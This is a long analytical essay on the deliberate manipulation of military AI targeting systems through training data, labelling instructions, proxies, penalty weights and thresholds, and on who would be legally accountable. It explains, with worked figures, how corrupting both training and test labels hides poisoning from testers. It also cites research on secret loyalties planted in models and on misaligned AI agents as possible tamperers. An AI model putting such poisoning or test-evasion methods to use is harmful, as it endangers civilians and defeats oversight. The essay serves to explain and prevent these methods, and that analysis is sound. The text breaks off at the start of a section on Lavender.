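# Deliberate manipulation of military AI through training data and deployment choices, and how to prevent it

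## How military AI gets its behaviour and who can change it

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to find targets in imagery, sort intelligence, plan operations and run supply lines. Much of it uses machine learning. To teach a program to tell an armoured personnel carrier from a delivery lorry, for example, engineers give it many images labelled with the right answer instead of writing out a rule. The program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Its behaviour therefore depends on which examples and labels the engineers used, and on which settings somebody chose after training.

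Anyone who helps choose a military AI system's training data or how it is deployed can change whom it reports as a target. Deliberate manipulation means doing this on purpose without telling the people who rely on the system. It doesn't require an unlawful order, so subordinates have no chance to refuse one.

### The kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision support system informs or recommends military decisions, such as targeting, that people then make. The difference matters most when the system makes an error. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, while a false recommendation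 does harm only if someone acts on it. A person could still catch the false recommendation, but how useful this safeguard is depends on how much time they have and what other information they can check. An analyst who gets the same blurred image the system used, already labelled "military vehicle", provides little independent check.

Either kind of system can contain different kinds of model. An image classifier only takes a picture and returns a score for each category it covers. A language model learns from a huge body of text to produce more text, so it can summarise a report, draft a plan or, with the right connections, operate other software. A military classifier typically learns from a limited collection of images, each labelled by a person and many taken from the force's own sensors. Developers of language models start with text from the public internet, where anyone can publish,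 and then do a smaller round of training on material that they mostly hold privately.

### How a targeting model is made

To build a vehicle classifier, a team first gathers images from drones and satellites and decides which regions, seasons and types of vehicle they should cover. Annotators then draw a box round each vehicle and label it "military" or "civilian". Somebody has to write the instructions that define these labels. A pickup with a machine gun bolted to the bed is easy to classify, but the instructions must also cover harder cases, such as a pickup that carried fighters last week and carries vegetables today.

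Sometimes the data does not capture what matters, so developers use a proxy, an indirect sign of it. SIPRI gives the example of raised arms as a proxy for surrender. Another example is phone activity as a proxy for the presence of civilians, which fails where people have little access to phones.

During training, the program predicts a label for each image, compares it with the label on file, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to bring the next prediction closer. It repeats this a huge number of times. Each adjustment depends on the label on file, whether or not that label matches the actual vehicle, so if the annotators were wrong in some consistent way, the program learns their error.

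After training, developers test the model on labelled images they kept back and count its mistakes. These test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and were labelled by the same annotators. If both sets contain the same fault, the test will not reveal it, because a model that reproduces the fault scores well.

The model produces a score, say 0.83, and someone has to set a threshold above which the system reports a target. Raising the threshold means the system wrongly reports fewer civilian vehicles but misses more military ones. Where to set it is a judgement about how many missed tanks are acceptable to avoid wrongly reporting one bus, and no technical fact can settle that.

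After the force deploys the system, conditions start to differ from those in the training data, and this growing mismatch is called data drift. SIPRI mentions a war in which the number of people with disabilities rises, or in which civilians start to move about differently. Developers may or may not retrain the model on newer data. Some systems also adjust to user feedback, and SIPRI warns that the outputs of these systems can drift towards one user's preferences.

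SIPRI writes about unintended bias, but someone could introduce the same bias deliberately at each of these points. A system biased on purpose might look identical to one biased by accident from the outside.

### What the errors look like in numbers

Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 vehicles in one district, 3,000 of them military and 7,000 civilian. At its current threshold it flags 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. (All these figures are invented; they describe no real system.)

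| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 2,850 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Civilian vehicles | 140 | 6,860 | 7,000 |
| All vehicles | 2,990 | 7,010 | 10,000 |

The 140 civilian vehicles in the first column are false positives. Precision is the share of the system's target reports that are correct:

precision = 2,850 ÷ (2,850 + 140) ≈ 95.3%

So roughly one flag in 21 marks a civilian vehicle, and an officer who sees only the list of flags cannot tell which one. The figure also depends on the district as well as the model. In a place with hardly any military vehicles, the same two error rates would give a far lower precision, because there would be few correct flags relative to false ones.

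In an invented example the true totals are known, but a real tester has to fill in the same table from labels. If some civilian vehicles are labelled as military, the tester will count attacks on them as successes.

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, bear on the 140. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, and to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise incidental harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent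 that it would break either of the other two rules.

The rules on distinction, verification and proportionality appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and SIPRI notes that they also bind every party to an armed conflict as customary law. A civilian car on the target list is a problem of distinction and verification. If the software fails to detect a family near a real target, the problem is proportionality, because the planners will have underestimated the harm.

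### Systems in use in late 2026

The Maven Smart System is a decision support system that the US military uses for targeting and many other tasks. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme to label drone imagery. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, describes software that takes in data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and automatically identifies possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. Its developer, the US company Palantir, says the software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. Maven includes more than image classifiers, and the same story mentions its use of Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic.

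The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has had access since 1 October.

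Much of the growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Terrill cites officials who say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Both figures come from officials promoting the system, and neither shows how many of the targets the software found first, how long anyone spent checking each one or how many were mistakes.

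GenAI.mil is a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 and offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok. The department intends the ChatGPT version for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. It has cleared that version for controlled unclassified information.

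Figures for GenAI.mil's use do not quite agree. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes Mazol as saying on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later, Stanley spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Weekly users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal, so one figure must be out of date or imprecise. It may be that the 1.7 million is out of date, since it was already in circulation at the end of August. Mazol also said the department will put frontier models, the most advanced available, on its secret and top-secret networks as well, which matters more for manipulation than the exact number of users.

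*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) lists Russia, China and Israel among the other states adopting AI decision support, and adds that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target US bases.

### Who can reach which stage

Data teams have the most direct control over the early stages. They choose the images, write the labelling instructions and clean up the results, and few people above them will ever open the files. Some of these teams work for the armed forces and some for contractors.

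Suppliers usually do the training and much of the testing, and they write the updates. Owning a system therefore does not guarantee control over it. Terrill notes, for example, that the government owns the Maven platform but Palantir developed it. An owner without the supplier's engineers may struggle to tell what changed between versions.

Commanders and officials seldom work with the data directly, but they influence the system by deciding which categories of target it should report, what error rate they will accept, where to set the threshold and whether to pay for retraining. An official who wants a longer target list can get one through any of these decisions without knowing how to code.

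Operators can change a military AI system after it is deployed, which loosens control over it. Stanley describes a department that develops algorithms and pushes them out to operators, who then rebuild the process. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that during the Iran campaign, staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications inside Maven in two weeks, and that about half are still in use. The report relies on one official's interview with a single outlet, and The Vanguard USA found no second report to confirm it. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force that embeds with units and builds tools for them on Maven and GenAI.mil.

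None of this is manipulation, and the Transportation Command tools the official described dealt with diplomatic cables, fuel and aircraft movements rather than targets. But it means a test before deployment covers only the system as it stood that day, and quite a few people can change what runs on it afterwards.

Outside states have no direct role in labelling the training data, but they can try to recruit someone who does, break into a network, compromise a supplier, or corrupt the data at its source. Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. Michael Aaron Cody argues in the opinion piece *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) that more users, credentials and software connections give a hostile intelligence service more places to get in. He cites no case of this happening through GenAI.mil.

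In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered responsibility for Maven transferred from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's chief AI office. By November that office had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging it to give the public the kind of information its predecessor had provided.

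### Who is most likely to try

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank nation-states as the actors most likely to tamper with advanced AI systems. States have the strongest motives, large budgets, knowledge of unpatched software flaws, and a record of sabotaging other critical technology, such as industrial control systems. The risk of exposure restrains them, because exposure could damage their diplomatic relations and provoke retaliation.

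Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to tamper with a model, since insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak, though they risk prosecution. They single out executives, who can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. An executive could, for instance, give the model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance the executive's interests. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior engineers, because they handle the data and the model directly and attract less attention.

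Terrorist groups are also moderately likely to make an attempt but less likely to succeed. They have the means only for crude methods, such as corrupting public datasets, which are easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne also listed misaligned AI agents, which are systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. They judged that the models of the time probably lacked the ability to carry out such an attack, but thought this could change soon. They left ordinary criminals out of the top group because ransomware and theft pay better.

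This ranking depends largely on access. Outsiders can plant material in the public text that language models learn from, but they cannot control whether it survives filtering or has the effect they want. Tampering with the later, private round of training mostly requires an insider, who can examine the filters and prepare data to get past them.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote about general-purpose frontier models, so their ranking does not transfer directly to an image classifier, even though one of their examples is a drone built to spare any target with a certain marking. A classifier's labelled imagery is more like the private round of training than the open internet. That probably moves insiders, and any state able to recruit them, up the ranking. It also adds officials and commanders who might alter their own side's targeting system and already have the authority to do so, a group the paper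 gives little attention.

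## How manipulation differs from misuse, and who answers for it

Manipulation means making a concealed change to a system, whether or not anyone broke an access rule. An official who tampers with his own side's targeting system may have every permission he needs. In misuse, the system works as specified, but someone uses it for a wrongful purpose.

### One strike told four ways

Suppose a drone films six lorries carrying flour to a besieged town, and a missile strike then destroys them and kills eleven people. The wreckage would look the same in each of the versions that follow.

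In a case of misuse, a commander wants the town to go hungry. The classifier correctly reports six civilian lorries, and he uses the report to find them and orders a targeting officer to strike. The officer can see that the lorries are civilian and could refuse.

In a case of honest error, the data team trains the classifier on images from an earlier war, in which almost every column of lorries belonged to an army, and nobody notices that relief lorries are missing. The classifier then labels a column of relief lorries as military vehicles, and the officer approves the strike in good faith.

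**Enemy attack.** A hostile intelligence service breaks into the labelling contractor's network and changes the data labels for relief lorries. It hopes the force will kill aid workers and lose its allies as a result. The officer gets the same false report and approves the strike.

In a case of manipulation, a senior data engineer on the force's own side wants the deliveries to stop. She has this kind of lorry labelled as military and records the change as a routine correction. The officer again gets a false report and approves the strike.

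| | Who acts | Who knows | Later uses affected | Who could have refused | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The commander | The commander and those who receive the order | None, unless he gives another order | The officer | Orders, messages, witnesses |
| Honest error | The data team, without meaning harm | Nobody | Every use on similar lorries until someone finds the fault | Nobody, since nobody knew of the fault | Training data, test results |
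| Enemy attack | The foreign service | The foreign service | Every use on similar lorries until someone finds the fault | Nobody on the force's side | Network logs, altered files, intelligence on the attacker |
| Manipulation | The engineer | The engineer and any helpers | Every use on similar lorries until someone finds the fault | Annotators, if they understood the purpose | Labelling instructions, change records, private messages |

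Armed forces rely on soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and a soldier who obeys one can be prosecuted, which gives him a reason to refuse. In the manipulation version, the officer sees only a report of military vehicles, and the instruction to the annotators looked routine, so neither the officer nor the annotators had an obvious reason to refuse.

To tell whether wrong labels come from manipulation or honest error, investigators have to find out who changed the labeling instructions and what that person knew.

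Enemy tampering overlaps with manipulation, because a foreign service that secretly alters training labels also changes the system's behaviour without telling its users. The same data check might catch both. But controls that keep outsiders off the network don't stop an engineer whose job is to edit the files. An enemy can also deceive a classifier by disguising army lorries as aid lorries, but that isn't manipulation because it leaves the system unchanged.

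The engineer's change makes the classifier less precise in later uses. The invented district has 3,000 military and 7,000 civilian vehicles, and in this example 100 of the civilian ones are relief lorries. The classifier flagged 2 of those lorries before the change and flags 90 after it, with its other results unchanged. The number of civilian vehicles it flags rises from 140 to 228, and precision falls from 95.3% to 92.6%. But testers who use her labels would count the 90 lorries as correctly flagged and calculate a precision of 95.5%, so the system would appear to have improved slightly.

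### Whether manipulation is only misuse at an earlier stage

One could object that the engineer is also misusing a tool, the training process, which works as specified when it reproduces the labels she supplies. On this view, a separate category for manipulation adds nothing and might make an old kind of wrongdoing look new.

Falsified intelligence gives the objection some support. An analyst who forges a report that the convoy is carrying rockets also deceives the officer, and we can condemn him without a new concept. Lies that spread far from their source are not new either. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. US officials repeated the story in public, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made it up.

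Still, Curveball told a particular story, and investigators could trace it to him and question him. A corrupted classifier produces a new false report every time a relief lorry drives past, and no person writes these reports. Even if a second source exposes one, the next will also be wrong.

Volkswagen's emissions software is a closer comparison. The carmaker programmed diesel cars to recognise official test conditions and run their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A driver who removes his own exhaust filter knowingly misuses one car. Volkswagen's customers added to the harm with every journey, and couldn't refuse because they didn't know about the software. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring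 emissions on the road instead of in a laboratory.

The comparison has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote explicit instructions that investigators could look for in the code, but a classifier trained on false labels contains no such instructions. The cars also had to behave differently under test to pass, which the classifier doesn't need to do if the test labels are wrong too.

The objection is mostly right about blame, because the engineer is as culpable as a commander who orders the strike openly. It is much weaker on prevention. Teaching officers to recognise unlawful orders and keeping a record of every order help against the commander but wouldn't stop the engineer.

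### Open policies and convenient neglect

A force might decide that any group of armed young men counts as hostile, and have its annotators label images accordingly. According to SIPRI, a system trained on data of this kind may report men who are hunting, or firing in the air at a celebration, as lawful targets. If the commanders, lawyers and analysts who use the system all know the rule, labelling the data this way isn't manipulation. It may well be unlawful, since Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But the people who have to apply the rule can object to it, and it is clear who adopted it.

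The case is harder when only some of them know. Armed forces have good reasons to keep targeting criteria secret from the enemy and the public, and doing so isn't manipulation. But if the commander knows that "hostile" means "young man with a rifle" and the analyst who approves each strike has been led to think it means a confirmed fighter, the commander is manipulating the system with respect to the analyst.

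Neglect is a harder case because nobody edits anything. An official might learn that the classifier is labelling relief lorries as military and put off the repair because he doesn't mind the result. An official who never learned of the fault is at most negligent. But if he knew, had the power to fix it, kept it for its effect and hid it from the users, he has chosen the system's behaviour almost as surely as the engineer did, and it is reasonable to call that manipulation.

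Intent is hard to prove because an overworked official and a cynical one can both leave a warning unanswered. Investigators would need to show that the official understood the warning and that the delay suited him, for example from a message or a refused offer of retraining. For unintended bias, SIPRI says a key question is whether someone could or should reasonably have anticipated it. That is easier to establish than intent, but it doesn't show whether the official was careless or acted deliberately.

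### Why policies refer to "unintended" bias

Policies on bias in military AI mostly deal with unintentional bias. SIPRI's 2025 report defines bias as a system being "unintentionally inclined" towards or against certain people in a systemic and unfair way. SIPRI's researchers knew of a broader definition that includes deliberate and even useful bias, such as programming a weapon to look for one type of enemy tank. They chose the narrower definition because states in these debates raise concerns only about that kind of bias.

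In an earlier SIPRI paper, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) proposed a definition without that restriction. They suggested that the term might refer to systemically skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class. That would include a system someone had skewed on purpose. They also noted that states had debated whether bias is intended or unintended. Even this definition fits the relief convoy badly, because the engineer selected a type of lorry rather than a social group.

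The US wording is older. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, used its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* to recommend five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Department adopted principles under those headings in February 2020. Under "equitable", it promised to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities", according to Public Citizen's *A.I. Joe*. Blanchard and Bruun quote the same promise from the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. A page from the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit, includes a nearly identical line in a set of commitments for states.

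Read literally, the promise doesn't cover an engineer who introduces bias on purpose. Other principles come closer because they would apply whatever the engineer intended. According to Public Citizen's summary, "traceable" calls for auditable methods and transparent data sources, and "reliable" calls for explicit purposes and constant testing. The department's principles as a whole are therefore less narrow than its description of bias.

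It is unclear how much force the 2020 principles still have. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that redefined "responsible AI" without mentioning them. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which seem to include the principles. Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy doesn't mention the ethical use of AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in a speech, "Gone are the days of equitable AI." He was attacking diversity policies, and the remark doesn't show that he would tolerate errors in targeting.

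The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, nonetheless treats the principles as current. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. The "unintended bias" principle is probably still formally in force but less influential than it was.

The Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI was never very binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, called the 2021 follow-up guidance a memo rather than a department instruction in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three of them didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*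 (2026) reports that the office overseeing this work had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were incomplete in April.

US policy in 2026 does address one kind of deliberate bias, political bias. Hegseth's strategy bars models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. In June the administration pledged never to develop or deploy AI to "embed ideological bias", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On 23 October, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a memo told acquisition leaders how to support "ideological neutrality" when they buy AI. These rules suit a chatbot that slants its answers, but they have little obvious bearing on an image classifier that labels flour lorries as army lorries.

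*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the June directive also calls for protecting AI systems from "unauthorized interference". That phrase covers the foreign service that broke into the contractor's network, but it is less clear whether it covers the engineer, who had authority to edit the labels.

### Intent and the data engineer

Criminal law applies to deliberate wrongdoing regardless of how a department words its principles. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or against vehicles on a protected humanitarian mission. The United States, Russia, China and Israel haven't joined, but the court can still try their nationals for crimes committed on the territory of a state that has.

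Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as the destruction of the convoy, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

Lawyers have long worried that nobody will meet this test when software is involved. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes a "responsibility gap" in which no human has the guilty mind that the crime requires, because an algorithm carries out the act or a person does so in reliance on one. That description fits cases of honest error. When someone has deliberately manipulated the system, that person did have a guilty mind, but months before the strike and nowhere near it.

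The engineer could be charged under Article 25(3)(a), which covers anyone who commits a crime through another person, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. The classic example is a murderer who has an unsuspecting waiter serve a poisoned drink. Here the officer is in the waiter's position. Charging the engineer as his accomplice wouldn't work, because he has committed no crime for her to assist.

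The court's judges ask whether the accused had control over the crime. Her lawyers could argue that she did not, because she chose neither the convoy nor the day, and the officer was free to reject the report. The prosecution could answer that the officer had no information except what she had corrupted. If she changed the labels in peacetime, her lawyers could also argue that her act lacked the connection with an armed conflict that every war crime requires. No international court appears to have ruled on such a case.

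Her motive matters too. If she wanted relief lorries destroyed, she meant to cause the result, and Article 30 doesn't require her to have been sure of success. If she only wanted a longer target list but knew the new labels would cover relief lorries, the prosecution would have to prove she knew that a strike on one would follow in the ordinary course of events.

The scale of manipulation could help to prove this. Say the classifier flags 90 relief lorries, and each flag has only a 5% chance of leading to a strike, independently of the others. The probability of at least one strike is then:

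1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99%

An engineer who knew these figures would be almost certain that somebody would be hit, though she couldn't say who. It is an open question whether judges would accept this kind of statistical certainty.

### The commander and the unknowing operator

A commander who asked the engineer to change the labels is in much the same legal position as she is. Article 28 covers a commander who had no part in the relabelling. He is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective command and control if he knew of them, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, punish or report them. The crimes must also result from his failure to control those forces properly. "Should have known" is a lower standard than Article 30's, and several reports of burning aid lorries might meet it.

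But Article 28 holds a commander responsible only for crimes by people under his command. An honest error involves no crime, so he can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. Manipulation may be a crime he answers for, provided the engineer served under him. If she worked for a contractor, he probably lacked effective control over her, and the relevant superiors would be her civilian managers. The standard for convicting them is harder to meet, because they must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

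A bill in the U.S. Congress, S.4697, defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Naming one officer makes it easier to know whom to question after a strike, but it wouldn't by itself identify who labeled the training data.

Once the commander learns of the fault, he can no longer claim ignorance about the next convoy if he keeps using the classifier. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has written about a related problem, the failure to stop autonomous weapons. The institute's *New publication* notice on her article gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians. Bo asks whether a person who could stop such an attack but doesn't commits a war crime by omission.

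The officer who approved the strike in good faith has the strongest defence of anyone involved. He believed he was attacking military vehicles, and under Article 32 a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it removes the required mental element. He still had a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Failing to do so may breach humanitarian law and end his career, but it isn't the same as intentionally attacking civilians. His defence weakens if colleagues had warned him that the classifier was mistaking aid lorries for army lorries and he approved the strike without checking further.

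### Whether recklessness is enough

An officer who ignores such a warning knowingly risks killing civilians, though he hasn't set out to kill them. Common-law systems call this recklessness. Many civil-law systems use a related concept, dolus eventualis, for someone who foresees a possible result and accepts it. Lawyers disagree about whether either can meet the intent requirement for the war crime of attacking civilians.

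Supporters of a lower standard start from Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which applies only "unless otherwise provided". Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" to describe attacks on civilians, and in 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that this word includes recklessness. Supporters argue that the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians should also cover recklessness.

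Opponents point out that the statute uses the word "intentionally", which does not suggest a looser test than the default, and that judges must resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The court's decisions have tended to support them. In 2009 judges in the Bemba case read Article 30 as excluding both recklessness and dolus eventualis, and in 2014 the appeals judges in the Lubanga case described the standard as virtual certainty.

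A standard of intent that includes risk-taking would better capture the wrong done by a person who knowingly accepts that civilians may die. But according to the Asser Institute's *New publication* notice on Bo's article about the responsibility gap, even this lower standard, dolus eventualis, would often be insufficient when people and machines select targets together. Working with such a system changes what its users perceive and understand, so they may never form the awareness of risk that the standard requires. For example, an officer who has watched a classifier identify a hundred lorries correctly may not consider that it could get the next one wrong.

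In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes the idea that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability, with or without AI. She also rejects the claim that autonomous weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy compared with people. Her article replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues for using such weapons.

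The dispute matters much less for an engineer who wanted the convoy destroyed, since she had full intent, than for the people around her. These include the supplier's manager who suspected something but shipped the update, the official who found the fault convenient, and the officer who ignored a warning. Most of them would probably escape conviction for attacking civilians under the strict standard, but some might be convicted under the lower one if prosecutors could show what each of them knew at the time.

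A state can owe reparation even if no court convicts anyone. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) distinguishes war crimes from violations of humanitarian law and from the internationally wrongful acts of states. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, including a strike by an officer whom an engineer had deceived. The state would still be responsible for the officer's strike if the engineer worked for a contractor.

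## Choosing and labelling data to change who is identified as a target

The engineer who had relief lorries labelled as military used the bluntest method available. She could have achieved a similar effect without false labels by leaving out certain images, rewording the definition of "military", choosing which signs to treat as evidence of hostility, or deciding which mistakes training penalises most.

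### Which examples go in

A team could produce a model that reports relief lorries as military by deliberately leaving out every image of one, and the result would be the same as if the omission were accidental. Every label in the collection is true, so checking them one by one will reveal nothing wrong. The team also has a ready excuse, because images cost money and every collection leaves something out.

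SIPRI describes two ways in which a skewed system harms civilians. One is misidentification, where the system reports a civilian as a lawful target, as it would with these lorries. The other is failure to identify, where the system doesn't detect that civilians are there. If the training images include nobody in a wheelchair, for example, the system may not detect wheelchair users near a target. Suppose a care home beside an ammunition store has 40 residents, 30 of them in wheelchairs. The system might count only ten people, and a planner who relies on that count might approve a strike that he would have refused at 40. Someone who wants more strikes approved could therefore remove some images of civilians from the training data without changing the target list.

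Some gaps in training data are unintentional. Surrenders are rarely filmed, so datasets contain few examples of them. SIPRI warns that a system trained to recognise only two raised arms as surrender may miss gestures used in other cultures. Even an honest team would struggle to fill this gap, which makes it hard to prove that another team left it on purpose.

### What the labels mean

The wording of the labelling instructions hardly matters for a tank, but it matters a great deal for a house that fighters are using as a temporary command centre, because the house is a lawful target only while they use it that way. Participants in SIPRI's workshop worried that a system might mistake local religious practices around a building for enemy activity.

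People are even harder to label, because in a war between a state and an armed group, the fighters often wear no uniform and the law doesn't give them the formal status of combatants. A person becomes a lawful target by taking a direct part in hostilities, or by performing functions that indicate membership of the armed group. If the labelling instructions define a member as someone who "fights for the group", annotators will label gunmen as members. If the definition is changed to "works for the group", and the group also runs a government, they will label clerks and firefighters as members too. Data teams often check quality by measuring how much annotators agree, but this wouldn't catch the change, because they would all be applying the new wording correctly.

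Lawyers disagree about how broad a target definition may be. Some experts cited by SIPRI think very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person or object individually. Others say the law gives armed forces wide discretion. According to SIPRI, a definition goes too far when it uses an unreasonable criterion that leads to foreseeable and systematic errors. A definition that includes firefighters would probably fail that test, but a lawyer would have to read the labelling instructions to notice.

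### Signs that stand in for hostility

SIPRI gives using prepaid phone cards and moving in armed groups as possible proxies for being a fighter. Either could be a real clue, but in some places men also carry rifles to hunt or celebrate, and SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo point out that migrant workers may rely heavily on prepaid phones.

Even a proxy strongly linked to fighting can select mostly civilians. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 adults, 2,000 are fighters. If 60% of the fighters and 10% of the civilians use prepaid phones, then 1,200 fighters and 9,800 civilians have them, so only about 11% of the people with prepaid phones are fighters. If half the civilians used them, as might happen in a district with many migrant workers, the share would fall to about 2%.

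Real systems combine many signs, which helps only if the signs don't share an innocent cause. War is one such cause, because a family that has fled its home may change its address, phone and daily movements at the same time. Disability is another, and SIPRI notes that a system with little data on people with sensory or intellectual impairments may classify shouting, or a failure to respond, as hostile.

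Proxies also let a developer single out a group without naming it. A developer who wanted a system to report one ethnic group more often wouldn't have to include ethnicity in the data, because dialect or home district might select much the same people. The choice would look like ordinary engineering unless somebody compared the results for different groups.

### Which mistakes training penalises

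During training, the program incurs a penalty for each wrong answer, and developers can make some penalties larger than others. Suppose vehicles of a certain appearance turn out to be military 30% of the time. With equal penalties, training pushes their score towards 0.30. If missing a military vehicle costs nine times as much as wrongly reporting a civilian one, training pushes the score towards:

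(9 × 0.30) ÷ (9 × 0.30 + 0.70) ≈ 0.79

The vehicles are no more likely to be military than before. But an officer whose threshold is 0.75 would have received no reports on them under the first scheme, and now he gets a report on every one. He may also take 0.79 to mean a 79% chance, when the real chance is 30%.

Developers often have good reasons to penalize one kind of error more than another during training. A system that watches for incoming missiles should treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm. In a targeting system, the same choice puts more civilians on the target list, and the only record of it may be one number in a training file. Honest testers could still discover the effect, because the extra false positives would appear in any test with correct labels.

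### Why the test can agree with the false labels

With 100 relief lorries in the invented district, the engineer's labels hid a small loss of precision from the testers. Suppose a larger aid operation raises the number to 500, while the total number of civilian vehicles stays at 7,000. Someone has all 500 labelled as military in both the training and test data. The new model flags 95% of the vehicles labelled as military, including the relief lorries, and 2% of the other 6,500 civilian vehicles.

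| | Vehicles | Flagged | How the test counts these flags | What they really are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 3,000 | 2,850 | Correct | Correct |
| Relief lorries | 500 | 475 | Correct | False positives |
| Other civilian vehicles | 6,500 | 130 | False positives | False positives |
| All vehicles | 10,000 | 3,455 | 3,325 correct | 2,850 correct |

reported precision = 3,325 ÷ 3,455 ≈ 96.2%

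true precision = 2,850 ÷ 3,455 ≈ 82.5%

Precision before the change was 95.3%, so the test shows a small improvement. But the actual share of flags that mark civilian vehicles has risen from under 5% to 17.5%.

To hide the manipulation, the engineer has to corrupt the labels in both the training and test sets, which is easy when the same annotators label both. If she had corrupted only the training set, the model would have scored 82.5% on a correctly labelled test, and somebody would have asked why. Ten times as many test images labelled by the same annotators would give the same 96.2%, and a stricter pass mark would only reject honestly trained models that score a little lower. To catch her, the force needs test labels from people she can't instruct.

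### What officers said about Lavender

The best-known public account of such choices in a real war concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence officers say the army used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, relied on six anonymous officers who said they had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

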